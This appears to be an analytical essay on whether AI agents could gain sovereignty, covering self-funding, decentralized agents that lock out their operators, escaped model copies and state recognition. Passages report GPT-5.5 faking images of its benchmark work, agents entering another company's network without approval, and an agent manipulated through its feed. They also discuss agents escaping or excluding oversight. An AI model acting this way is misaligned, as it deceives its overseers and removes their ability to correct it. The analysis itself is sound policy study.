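An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost. Qu and colleagues write this as:

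E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is expected revenue. Inference is the cost of running the model, and retries are the cost of work that fails and has to start again.

They cite one agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or at most ten cents a post. They also cite the makers of another system, MiniMax M2.5, who report that it can run for about a dollar an hour. As a worked example, combining these figures gives the following daily budget.

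| Item | Per day |
|---|---|
| Revenue, at $200 a week | $28.57 |
| Running the model for 24 hours at $1 an hour | $24.00 |
| Left for tools, cloud services, transaction fees and failures | $4.57 |

The agent breaks even only if everything apart from the model costs less than $4.57 a day. If the model cost $1.20 an hour instead of $1, it would cost slightly more than the full $28.57 a day. But if the agent could write the same posts in twelve hours, it would have $16.57 left after paying for the model.

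The example combines two unrelated systems. A week is too short to tell whether income will last, since a blog can lose most of its readers when a search engine changes its rankings. The $200 also presumably went to the man who built the agent. To be self-funding, the agent would need to hold the money and decide how to spend it.

An AI agent that paid its own way would still not be independent. Its host could close its account, and its developer could retrain it even if it were profitable. Independence doesn't strictly require self-funding either, since many poor countries rely on foreign aid for much of their budgets without giving donors any place in their governments. Self-funding matters mainly because it removes the sponsor, one of the people who could say no to the agent.

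Developers may also not want to give up the income. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for what an agent's copies earn. Each copy could keep everything it earns, all the copies could share one account with the developer, or each could keep its own account and pay the developer part of any surplus as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A shared account leaves the developer with a good deal of power, because the developer can empty it. The tax is more like the tribute some states paid to an empire, which could burden them without giving the empire any say in their laws.

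### Can agents earn their keep?

Qu and colleagues cite a 2.5 percent success rate on freelance work as evidence that agents were not yet ready to support themselves. That figure, now out of date, comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, video editing and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each piece of work with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

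Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* names the leading model as Anthropic's Fable 5, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results, says that Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because of an interruption, but would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed the rest.

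Profit depends on revenue and spending as well as the success rate. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. 新智元 also reports a spending limit per project of $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other agents. If clients paid $600 for each success and nothing for a failure, the expected revenue would be as follows.

| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
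|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 16.1% | $97 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

If each agent spent up to its limit every time, Fable 5 would lose about $53 per attempt despite having the best success rate, and Opus 4.8 would roughly break even. These are rough estimates, because the agents may have spent much less than their limits and the projects they completed may have been worth less than the average.

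The test is easier than real business in one way, because the agents are given projects and don't have to find clients. A freelancer whose work was unacceptable five times out of six would soon run out of clients. The test is harder in another way, because it covers 23 fields and a real agent could stick to the few it was good at. Qu and colleagues note that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, and perhaps only some of the time.

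To specialize like this, an agent would have to know which of its work is good, and the same results give some reason to doubt that it can. AI evaluators tried by the Center for AI Safety overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the model itself.

Self-funding in a narrow trade therefore looks plausible with 2026 models, though covering expenses in a good week is far from doing so for years. Qu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that they had found limited evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. Because the best success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, cost and reliability may soon matter more than ability. Even a rich agent would still have to deal with its host and its developer.

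### Agents that lock their operators out

Some developers have tried to design AI agents that are free from outside authority, including the developers' own. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying "decentralized" AI agents, which run partly on blockchains (records that many computers maintain jointly) or in sealed hardware. In the ideal version, the agent alone holds the keys to its cryptocurrency wallet, and nobody can alter the agent after launch.

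Their main reason is that they distrust people. Investors in a fund have to worry that its manager will steal their money. One interviewee said that people trust these agents because no human holds the keys, so no human can suddenly sell off everything the agent owns.

Hu and colleagues distinguish an autonomous agent, which works without constant oversight but which a higher power may still take over, from a sovereign one, which operates where "no higher power can override its decisions". They classify decentralized agents as sovereign and centralized ones as not. Their definition is a good description of excluding outside authority in practice, but it doesn't cover whether the agent has a right to exclude it.

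The interviews support a weaker conclusion, that operators have given up some of their power over the agents but other people still have plenty. One developer said that his team could not even get into its agent's email account, but he also described a system in which one person, a group acting together or the members of an online organization could control the agent's updates. On another project, his team had added a switch that stops an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Another interviewee said that most current agents would collapse without outside data and services.

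Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Similarly, an AI agent that holds the keys to a wallet can decide how to spend its money and still be under outside authority, because somebody else may have trained the model that makes the decision, and a company may be running that model on its own servers.

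Suppose an operator really did shut out everyone, including himself. He could no longer overrule the agent, so its control would not be delegated. He would be like someone who leaves money to a foundation in his will. Alfred Nobel can't interfere with the Nobel Prizes, but his instructions still determine what they are for. The foundation's trustees can at least reinterpret those instructions. An agent that had to follow its operator's instructions literally could not choose its own purposes, even though no outsider could interfere with it.

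An operator who locks himself out can no longer fix mistakes. Language models make things up and sometimes behave badly, and Hu and colleagues point out that the features that stop an operator from stealing also stop him from intervening. A switch that let someone intervene would solve this problem, but whoever held it would be the outside authority that the design was supposed to exclude.

Even if an AI agent's operator can't interfere with it, other outsiders still might. In one experiment, people flooded an agent's Twitter feed with messages about a cryptocurrency token until the agent believed that it owned the token. Ordinary propaganda doesn't breach a state's sovereignty, because the state's institutions still decide how to respond. The interference with the agent seems more serious, and more like forging entries in a country's land registry, because the agent's record of what it owned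 was part of how it governed itself.

The best-known agent of this kind is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on Twitter and obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. After its holdings grew to millions of dollars, its creator, Andy Ayrey, considered a charitable trust whose trustees would hold the money and help the AI "mature". Greece had a similar arrangement after 1832, when Bavarian regents governed until the young king came of age. Trustees might well improve Truth Terminal's behavior, but they would be outsiders within its authority structures.

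Current decentralized agents therefore get at most "partly" for exclusion in fact, with a note that the exclusion may cover little more than the wallet. They get "no" for exclusion by right. An agent has no right to ignore a court order just because the court would struggle to enforce it, even if, as Hu and colleagues argue, ordinary law works badly against agents that operate across borders and have no legal personality. One interviewee, whose team could still keep its agent running or stop it, thought the team remained legally responsible for whatever the agent did.

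### Escaping and excluding

Ronald Biggs helped rob a British mail train in 1963, escaped from a London prison in 1965 and later settled in Brazil. A Scotland Yard detective found him in Rio de Janeiro in 1974 but went home without him because Brazil would not hand him over. Biggs had escaped British authority, but Brazil, not Biggs, had excluded it. Britain never gave up its right to hold him, and when he flew back in 2001, the police arrested him and he returned to prison.

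If a developer loses a copy of a model, the copy is in much the same position as Biggs before the detective found him. It excludes outside authority in fact, but only while nobody can reach it, and the sheet should note that condition. To exclude an authority in the full sense, an AI would have to refuse it openly, as Brazil did, and the authority would have to accept that it had no right to insist.

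The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were even less free of outside authority than Biggs. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* discusses OpenAI agents that reached the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone's approval. The essay calls them rogue but "not truly sovereign", because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have switched the agents off.

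The same essay argues that truly self-sovereign agents are inevitable, a stronger claim than that of Qu and colleagues, who call them a near-term possibility. The essay offers little evidence about timing, but its proposal for dealing with such agents is more useful here. Ownerless agents would have permanent identities, and those that obeyed the law could trade openly. Those that committed crimes would lose access to the legitimate economy, and the authorities could freeze their assets.

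An agent that joined this scheme would accept outside authority over its property, so in practice it would exclude less outside authority than an agent in hiding. In exchange, it could keep its earnings without the risk that someone would seize them simply because it had no owner. If the scheme also limited what the authorities could do to a law-abiding agent, it would be a small step toward a right to exclude them. Members of the European Union made a similar trade when they accepted common institutions in return for common benefits, although they had far more bargaining power.

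The main developers say that their models are to remain under human oversight, as Anthropic and OpenAI's chief executive both did in the November argument about handing power to AI. These statements don't prove that the oversight works, but they are good evidence about exclusion by right, because the companies with the strongest legal claim to the models say they intend to keep it. If a model escaped, its developer would still claim the right to bring it back, as Britain did with Biggs.

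## Testing international legal sovereignty: recognition by states

No AI has international legal sovereignty, because no state recognizes one. Brazil had it in 1974, when it refused to hand over Ronald Biggs and Britain had to accept the refusal because it recognized Brazil as a legal equal. If a lost copy of an AI model refused to come back, the developer's government would treat it as missing property.

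Under Krasner's basic rule, states recognize legally independent territorial entities that can make voluntary agreements. An AI has no territory, and the law treats it as the property of a person or company. Lawyers disagree about whether recognition creates a state (the constitutive theory) or only acknowledges one that already exists (the declaratory theory), but an AI currently fails the test under either theory.

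### What recognition brings

A recognized state can make treaties and join international organizations. Its diplomats cannot be prosecuted in the countries where they serve, and foreign courts usually refuse to judge its official acts. If Japan recognized an AI, the AI could hold Japan to a treaty on the supply of computer chips. It could also keep a copy of itself on a server in its Tokyo embassy, which the police could not enter without its permission, even with a warrant.

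Recognition can decide a court case, as a dispute over timber shows. In 1919, Soviet officials seized the stock of a company called Luther, and the Soviet government later sold some of it to a firm that brought it to England. Luther sued the firm and won in 1920, because Britain did not recognize the Soviet government and the judge would not treat the seizure as a government's act. Britain recognized that government before the appeal in 1921, and Luther lost, although the facts of the seizure had not changed.

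Krasner adds that recognition makes agreements easier to reach, helps a state obtain foreign aid and gives its leaders some prestige. Recognition doesn't guarantee success, and a number of recognized states have failed.

### States often break the rule

Krasner estimated that a quarter to a third of recognized states lacked either effective government or freedom from outside authority. If states followed the rule, he argued in 2013, recognition would be easy to predict, because they would recognize every entity that governed a territory effectively and independently, and no others.

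Many former colonies were recognized from the start but had very little effective government. The Europeans had left them few roads, schools or trained officials, and some soon fell into civil war. Krasner thinks the former rulers recognized them anyway because it was convenient. By the end of the 1950s, governing a colony usually cost more than it brought in, but the Europeans still had interests there and needed somebody to sign agreements with.

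Byelorussia and Ukraine were founding members of the United Nations in 1945, although they had no independence. They were republics of the Soviet Union, and Moscow ran their foreign policy. Soviet negotiators had first asked for seats for all 16 Soviet republics. Roosevelt and Churchill wanted Stalin in the new organization, and at Yalta they agreed to two extra seats. Members of the European Union also keep full recognition despite their limited autonomy.

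Other states had to accept limits on their autonomy to get recognition. After the First World War, the major powers required more than 25 new states to protect their minorities, and European governments made similar demands of Yugoslavia's successors in the 1990s. Most of these states would have preferred unconditional recognition, but nobody offered it.

Some effective governments, meanwhile, have little or no recognition. The table updates the figures Krasner gave in 2013.

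| Entity | Recognition in 2013, according to Krasner | More recent position |
|---|---|---|
| Somaliland | No state | Israel, since December 2025 |
| Northern Cyprus | Turkey | Turkey |
| Abkhazia | Six UN members | Fewer, after Vanuatu and Tuvalu withdrew |
| Taiwan | About 20 UN members | 12 states by 2024, including the Holy See |
| Kosovo | About half of UN members | More than half by Kosovo's own count, though Serbia says some have withdrawn |

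Somaliland declared independence in 1991 and gained its first recognition in December 2025, when it and Israel recognized each other, as i24NEWS's *Israeli ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland as embassy plans advance* (2026) recounts. Israel Herald's *Breakaway region opens first embassy in Israel* reported in June 2026 that Israel was still the only state to have recognized Somaliland. That autumn, an Israeli diplomat became the first ambassador from any sovereign state to take up a post there, according to Israel National News' *Historic first* (2026). Since Krasner set no minimum number of recognitions, Somaliland should now be marked "partly", with the count beside it, as would an AI recognized by one state.

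Even the requirement of territory has exceptions. The Order of Malta, a Catholic order that runs hospitals and ambulances, lost Malta to Napoleon in 1798 and now has little more than a few buildings, but more than a hundred states still exchange ambassadors with it. The order is a weak precedent for an AI, because its standing goes back to the Crusades and people run it. But it shows that governments can extend diplomatic privileges to an entity without a country when they want to.

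### Why capability is not enough

Nauru has about 12,000 people and a seat at the United Nations. Taiwan has more than 23 million people and makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, yet it has been losing diplomatic recognition for decades. This happened because China became richer and more influential and one government after another chose relations with Beijing instead, not because Taiwan's government got worse at governing.

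An AI can't earn recognition by becoming more capable, just as Taiwan can't earn it by making better chips. Even if an AI ran a payment network faultlessly for twenty years, it would fail this test if every government preferred to treat it as someone's property. It might pass the other tests through its own abilities, such as by gaining control over what crosses a border or keeping outsiders from changing its goals.

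An AI's failure also isn't permanent, because governments can change their minds for reasons that have little to do with the entity they are judging. Somaliland's institutions were already working in 1999. By 2025 it had something Israel wanted, most likely its location. allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) reports that when the ambassador presented his credentials, Somaliland's president stressed its position on the Gulf of Aden, near the Red Sea shipping corridor.

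### What a state could gain by recognizing an AI

States would have the best reason to recognize an AI if they needed somebody to sign agreements with, as the Europeans did when they recognized their former colonies. If an AI controlled a network that Kenya depended on, and no company or government could make promises on the AI's behalf, Kenya might want the AI's own promise. Recognition would make that promise a treaty obligation, which other states would have some interest in seeing the AI keep.

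A government might also recognize an AI to hurt a rival. Krasner thinks Russia recognized Abkhazia to weaken Georgia. If an American company lost control of a valuable model, a government hostile to the United States could recognize the model and then reject American demands for its return as interference in another sovereign's affairs.

Money could be enough to persuade a small state to recognize an AI. Nauru recognized Abkhazia in 2009, reportedly while asking Russia for $50 million in aid. The Marshall Islands already earns fees by registering foreign-owned ships. An AI with a large income might offer such a government far more than the government could raise in taxes.

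The most cynical reason for a state to recognize an AI would be to gain a vote. A state that secretly controlled an AI could sponsor it for membership of an international organization, as Stalin did with Byelorussia. The AI would have recognition but almost nothing else, since its sponsor could still retrain it. Other members would presumably resist, but in 1945 they accepted two such Soviet seats to get something they wanted more.

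An AI might have to give up some of its independence to gain recognition. States could demand the right to inspect its code or veto changes to its goals, much as the major powers made minority rights a condition of recognition. Such an agreement might be sensible, but it would reduce the AI's Westphalian sovereignty.

### What would deter a state

Recognition would limit what a government could do to the AI. Suppose Portugal recognized an AI that later froze thousands of accounts at a bank in Lisbon. Today the bank could sue whoever operates the system, but after recognition the AI could claim that the freeze was an official act of a sovereign, and a Portuguese court might have to refuse the case.

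Governments would also worry about precedent. African states have long refused to recognize breakaway regions because they fear for their own borders, which is one reason Somaliland waited so long for recognition. A government with its own AI companies would have a similar fear, since the next candidate for recognition might be a system it currently regulates.

Other states could retaliate against a state that recognized an AI. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods, even though Lithuania had not recognized Taiwan. A state that recognized a runaway American model could expect at least as much retaliation from the United States.

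It is also unclear what a government would be recognizing. France has had several constitutions since 1900, but its treaties survived each change because everyone agreed it was still France. If an AI made a thousand copies of itself, would each copy be bound by its treaties, and would each have a vote? If somebody replaced its goals, would the new system still be bound by the old one's promises? A government would want answers before it signed anything, and the law of treaties doesn't provide them.

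At present, these deterrents seem much stronger than the possible gains, because no AI controls anything that a government can't get by dealing with a company. If one did, a government's need for a reliable promise could outweigh its worries about precedent.

### What the law does instead

For now, the law attributes an AI's actions to a person or an organization. In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to enact. Under this model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

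For example, a hotel chain's AI might order 10,000 pillows when the chain needed 100. The order would count as the chain's own, even though nobody there expected it, and other rules would decide whether the chain had to pay. The official guide to the model law describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". An AI may therefore negotiate a whole contract without being a party to it. This matters for Krasner's rule because an AI that makes agreements for somebody else hasn't shown that it can enter into agreements of its own.

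A Canadian tribunal has taken a similar view. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Tennessee's bill as pending, while *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of bills in twelve states, lists it as passed. Oklahoma's House approved its own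 bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports.

Supporters of these laws want, among other things, to keep humans accountable for harm. But personhood can bring duties as well as rights, and *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026) describes legal scholars who think it may soon be necessary to take legal action against the AI itself as well as the company behind it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also argues that a ban adds little because existing law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm.

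Legislatures can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review seems to go too far when it says they close the question of AI personhood permanently. The laws also have no direct effect on international recognition. In the United States, only the president has the power of recognition, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, so Idaho could neither recognize an AI as a sovereign nor stop the president from doing so.

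A proposal from Australia would make the link between an AI and a person much tighter. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an official register that would list every agent that does anything of consequence, along with the legal person who answers for it and the limits of its authority. Other parties' systems would check the entry before dealing with the agent. The proposal is not government policy, and its proposers are also designing one of the technical standards it would use.

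They compare the AI register to those for companies, cars and ships. The comparison with ships is good because a ship registered in Panama comes under Panama's authority without becoming its equal. Registration would likewise place an AI under a state's law, so it would not amount to recognition as the state's equal.

Under this scheme, an agent without an owner could not register, and registered participants would refuse to deal with it. Hyperdimensional's more permissive proposal would let ownerless agents trade as long as they obeyed the law. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the law should one day treat such an agent as a person. They also concede that their scheme can't stop someone determined to operate outside it, and that its benefits depend on how many agents register.

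Company law might offer an AI an indirect route to legal personhood. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands allow decentralized organizations, which run partly on code, to become legal entities. Blycha and colleagues point out that the status belongs to the organization and not to any autonomous system within it. They also cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that existing American company law could let an algorithm direct a company. Even if he is right, the result would be a company, which can own property but is not the equal of a state.

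Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. The announcement was mainly publicity, but even a serious grant of citizenship would have put Sophia under Saudi authority.

### Force against an AI on another state's territory

An unrecognized AI that attacked a country would raise the question of where that country could strike back. Some governments hold that a state may use force against an armed group in another country without that country's consent if it is unwilling or unable to deal with the group. The United States relied on this "unwilling or unable" doctrine when it attacked the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014.

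The doctrine is controversial. Syria, Cuba and Venezuela objected when the United States used it in 2014. Russia also condemned the American operation, although it had invoked the doctrine itself in 2002 against Chechen fighters in Georgia. The attacking state also decides for itself whether the other country is unable to act, and nobody has to review that decision.

Terranova (2023) argues in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* that AI will make the doctrine more dangerous for poor countries. Armed groups may soon get cheap AI weapons, such as drone swarms, that the poorest governments cannot stop. Those governments would count as "unable", and stronger states could then repeatedly use force on their territory. She would therefore drop the word "unable" and let a victim state use force without consent only if the host country refused both to deal with the threat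 and to accept enough help.

Her argument concerns people who use AI as a weapon and doesn't treat an AI as the armed group, but it can be extended to an AI that acts on its own. Suppose such an AI, running on servers in Malawi, sends armed drones against Norwegian oil platforms. Under the existing doctrine, Norway might claim a right to bomb the data center if Malawi couldn't shut it down. Under Terranova's version, Norway would first have to offer Malawi help.

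In both versions, the bombing concerns Malawi's sovereignty. Norway would owe Malawi an explanation for it but owe the AI nothing. If states had recognized the AI, it could invoke the United Nations Charter's ban on force in its own name, though Norway would still have a right to defend itself.

The doctrine would rarely apply to the incidents seen so far. It requires an armed attack, and Terranova focuses on physical attacks because few known cyberattacks, if any, have been serious enough to qualify. An AI copying some health statistics would not qualify. Force might also be pointless against a system with copies in forty countries. As a second-best reform, Terranova suggests that the victim state should show it can deal with the threat better than the host state can. Norway would struggle to show this if the AI could keep running from Peru an hour after the bombing.

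### Dealing with an AI without recognizing it

Governments often do business with entities they don't recognize. The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979 so that it could recognize the government in Beijing. That year, Congress passed a law under which American courts and agencies treat Taiwan much like any other foreign state. The American Institute in Taiwan, formally a private nonprofit, does the work of an embassy, and the United States still sells Taiwan weapons. Krasner points out that lack of recognition hasn't cut Taiwan off from the world economy. Somaliland, too, had a foreign-supported HIV program when the rest of Somalia had none.

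Governments can also refuse recognition in writing. In 2020, the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban on withdrawing foreign troops from Afghanistan. The text used the Taliban's own name for their government, each time adding that the United States did not recognize it as a state.

A government could deal with an AI in the same way. If an AI controlled the network that carried most of Kenya's wages, the central bank might promise not to raid the AI's servers, and the AI might promise to publish its rules and keep processing payments. Kenya could negotiate through a private company set up for this and state in the agreement that it was not granting recognition to anyone.

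The AI would get less from this agreement than from a treaty. If Kenya broke its promise, the AI could not complain to the International Court of Justice, which hears cases only between states. Kenya could also have trouble if the AI broke its promise, because there might be no owner to sue. The agreement would last mainly because each side needed the other, although this is also true of many treaties.

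Such dealings could become common, and they should not be mistaken for recognition. In 1967, Roy Bates, a former British army major, occupied an abandoned sea fort off the English coast and declared it the Principality of Sealand. When he took a German citizen prisoner there in 1978, West Germany sent a diplomat to negotiate the man's release. Bates claimed the visit amounted to recognition, but West Germany had only wanted its citizen back. If a finance minister negotiates with an AI over a payment network, the sheet should list the talks, but the mark for recognition should stay at "no" unless the minister's government says it accepts the AI as an equal.

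## Reading the results together: worked profiles and common mistakes

An AI that finance ministers negotiate with could have "no" for recognition and "yes" for several other marks. Mixed marks like these are more useful side by side, as a sovereignty profile, than added into a total. Somalia in the 1990s had two clear marks, for recognition and for its acknowledged right to keep outsiders out. An AI that decided what entered a network, and that nobody could overrule, might also have two, for interdependence control and exclusion in fact. Their totals would be equal, although they would have no mark in common.

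### How many profiles are possible

If each of the six marks is either yes or no, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible profiles. Allowing "partly" and "untested" raises the number to 4⁶ = 4,096. Domestic authority, exclusion by right and recognition all require somebody to acknowledge a right. An AI whose authority nobody acknowledges therefore gets "no" on these three, and only the other three marks can vary, which leaves 2³ = 8 profiles.

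| Interdependence control | Domestic control | Exclusion in fact | Is it possible for an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes, such as a chatbot that its developer can retrain |
| No | No | Yes | Yes, such as a lost copy of a model that rules nobody |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if it decides what enters a network but makes no rules inside |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it does both |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
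| Yes | No | No | No, if an outsider can rewrite its goals at will |
| No | Yes | No | No, for the same reason |
| Yes | Yes | No | No, for the same reason |

The rule about delegated control eliminates the last three profiles. Anyone who can rewrite an AI's goals at will can also overrule whatever it controls, so the AI loses both control marks as well as exclusion in fact. By contrast, a lender with two of the six votes on an AI's budget compromises its independence but can't overrule it, which is why the sheet allows "partly". Similarly, Andorra runs its own customs service even though France and Spain appoint some of its judges.

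The "unlikely" profile conflicts with Krasner's link between losing control of a border and losing control inside it. If an AI can't keep anyone out of its network, a user it suspends can come back under another name. The AI might still enforce its rules if it held a deposit from every user, so this profile is improbable but not impossible. An AI without acknowledged authority is therefore likely to have one of four profiles.

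States vary more. *Recognition Organized Hypocrisy Once Again* claims that every possible combination of recognition, autonomy and effective government exists in the contemporary world. These three attributes allow eight combinations, but all of Krasner's unrecognized examples in the paper govern effectively. Perhaps this is because hardly anyone would consider an unrecognized entity that governs nobody a polity. Most AI systems are unrecognized and govern nobody.

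### Profiles of four AI systems

**A freight agent.** A company in Denmark builds an agent that books freight for small exporters, and runs it on its own servers. On the strict reading, the agent gets six "no" marks because it has no territory, border or public office. It does no better on the functional reading:

- Interdependence control is "no" because the agent sends goods across borders without deciding what anyone else may send.
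- Domestic authority is "no" because shipping lines that honor its bookings are accepting the company's right to make contracts.
- Domestic control is "no" because the company can cancel anything the agent does.
- Exclusion in fact is "no" because the company can retrain it.
- Exclusion by right is "no" because the company owns it.
- Recognition is "no" because no state recognizes it.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes this dependence as typical, because every action of today's agents ultimately depends on a person who holds the legal identity, bank account or cryptographic keys. Giving the freight agent its own cryptocurrency wallet would not change any of the six marks because, as Allen and colleagues point out, a wallet doesn't make an agent harder to shut down.

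**A screening AI.** Ghana's central bank uses an AI to screen every payment that enters or leaves the country, and the bank's staff can reverse any decision. On the strict reading, there is a real border, but the bank is the public authority that regulates it, so the mark for interdependence control goes to Ghana. The functional reading gives the same result because the AI's control is delegated whatever we count as a border. People who accept a refused payment accept the bank's right to refuse it, and any penalties are also the bank's, so both domestic marks are "no". Both exclusion marks are "no" as well, because the bank can replace the AI and has the right to do so. No state recognizes the AI.

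The screening AI therefore has the same six marks as the freight agent, although it affects every importer in Ghana. The sheets differ in whose power they record, a government's or a Danish company's. If a foreign vendor could secretly change what the AI treats as suspicious, Ghana's own sheet would need a note as well, because an outsider would be helping to govern Ghana's border.

**An ownerless agent.** A translator in Oslo launches an agent that sells translations and pays for its own servers, then dies without leaving anyone the passwords. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) describe how an agent could end up like this if its owner dies or loses the keys, or if the online organization that owns it dissolves because its members have lost interest. The agent would carry on trading. This case is still hypothetical, since Qu and colleagues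 knew of no fully self-sovereign agent when they wrote in April 2026.

The agent gets six "no" marks on the strict reading, for the same reasons as the freight agent. On the functional reading, it moves its own money and files across borders but decides nothing about other people's, so it has no interdependence control. It has customers rather than subjects, and they can go to another translator, so it gets neither domestic mark.

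The agent gets a "partly" for exclusion in fact. Nobody can rewrite its goals, but Hu and Fangting note that outsiders could still freeze its money or refuse it service. Refusing service is only pressure, since any business may turn down a customer. But a digital currency issuer that can freeze the agent's balance has authority over the agent's property, and so does a host that can close its account. The agent gets a "no" for exclusion by right because the translator's heirs presumably own it, even though they can't log in. It also gets a "no" for recognition.

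**A payment-network AI.** Suppose thirty countries settle all their trade through one network run by an AI. No government can avoid the network, and nobody can overrule the AI or change its goals. The AI decides which payments may cross between countries. It also makes every bank on the network keep a deposit with it, and takes fines from that deposit if the bank breaks its rules.

Here too the strict reading gives six "no" marks. The borders are real, but the AI isn't a public authority, and it has no territory from which to exclude anyone. On the functional reading, it gets "yes" for interdependence control, domestic control over the banks, and exclusion in fact. Domestic authority is "no" because the banks comply only to keep their deposits and access. Exclusion by right is "no" because governments still regard the AI as the property of whoever built it, and recognition is "no" because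 none of them accepts it as an equal. These three "yes" marks are the most an AI can have without anyone acknowledging its authority.

### Comparison with Taiwan, Somalia and a technology firm

The table gives the marks on the functional reading. On the strict reading, every mark for the four AI systems and the technology firm becomes "no", while Taiwan and Somalia keep theirs because they have territory.

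| Entity | Interdependence control | Domestic authority | Domestic control | Exclusion in fact | Exclusion by right | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight agent | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Screening AI | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ownerless agent | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Payment-network AI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
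| Somalia in the 1990s | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Large technology firm | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |

The firm's marks are the most debatable. It decides what millions of people may post or sell, and some of them probably think it has the right to decide. But courts and regulators can overrule it, although those in a small country may struggle to do so. It gets "no" for exclusion in fact because a court can order it to change how it runs itself.

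The freight agent is most like a department of the technology firm. The firm itself differs from the agent because it is a legal person and can sue a government that treats it unfairly, sometimes successfully. The screening AI resembles a technology firm working under a government contract, but the firm could refuse to renew the contract or ask for more money.

The ownerless agent has more in common with Somalia. In *Pervasive Not Perverse* (1997), Krasner observes that outsiders leave many failed states alone because their collapse doesn't affect anyone powerful. An agent that earns a modest income from translations could go undisturbed for the same reason. Outsiders did intervene in Somalia, where the United States sent troops in 1992 and Ethiopia did so later in the decade. But Somalis could appeal to a right that the Security Council affirmed, whereas the agent would have no such right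 if a company froze its money. The agent also runs efficiently, unlike Somalia's government.

Taiwan is the best match for the payment-network AI, because other countries have to deal with both of them whether or not they recognize them. Krasner credits Taiwan with stable government, effective control and freedom from much outside influence, and says that it lacks only recognition. The AI lacks recognition too, but it also lacks acceptance of its authority, which only the people under its rules could give. Taiwan's citizens elect their government and mostly accept its right to tax them, and they would still pay their taxes if the last dozen states that recognize Taiwan stopped doing so. The banks would probably leave the AI's network if they found a way around it.

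### How an assessment goes wrong

Suppose the freight agent makes 40,000 provisional bookings at the port of Rotterdam to secure space for its customers. Other exporters can't book anything for nine hours, until the company's engineers shut the agent down. A careless assessor might then change four of the agent's marks to "yes".

| Mark changed to "yes" | The assessor's reason |
|---|---|
| Interdependence control | Dutch exporters couldn't send goods through their own port |
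| Domestic authority | Shipping lines honor the contracts the agent makes |
| Domestic control | Exporters had to do without bookings |
| Exclusion in fact | Nobody stopped the agent for nine hours |

All four reasons are true, and all four marks are wrong.

The mark for interdependence control mistakes damage to the port for control gained by the agent. The agent set no conditions that an exporter could have met to get a booking. This mistake is easy to spot because the evidence describes only what somebody lost, not a decision about anyone else's goods.

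A finding of domestic authority is wrong here because it credits the agent with the operating company's power. Replacing the agent's name with the company's is a quick check. "Shipping lines honor the contracts the company makes" is just as true, and it explains why they honor them, since the company can pay them and they can sue it.

The mark for domestic control counts the blocked bookings a second time. This mistake is easy to make because Krasner didn't always classify border control the same way. In 2001 he treated it as a separate meaning of sovereignty. His 1997 and 2013 articles used three meanings and put control over cross-border flows under domestic sovereignty, which in the 2013 version covers activities "within and across its borders". An assessor who combines the 2001 and 2013 definitions will count border control twice.

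To check for double counting, the assessor can cross out one piece of evidence and count the marks that lose their support. Without the blocked bookings, two of the freight agent's marks lose theirs. The payment-network AI passes this check because its deposits and fines would still support the mark for domestic control even if it never refused another payment.

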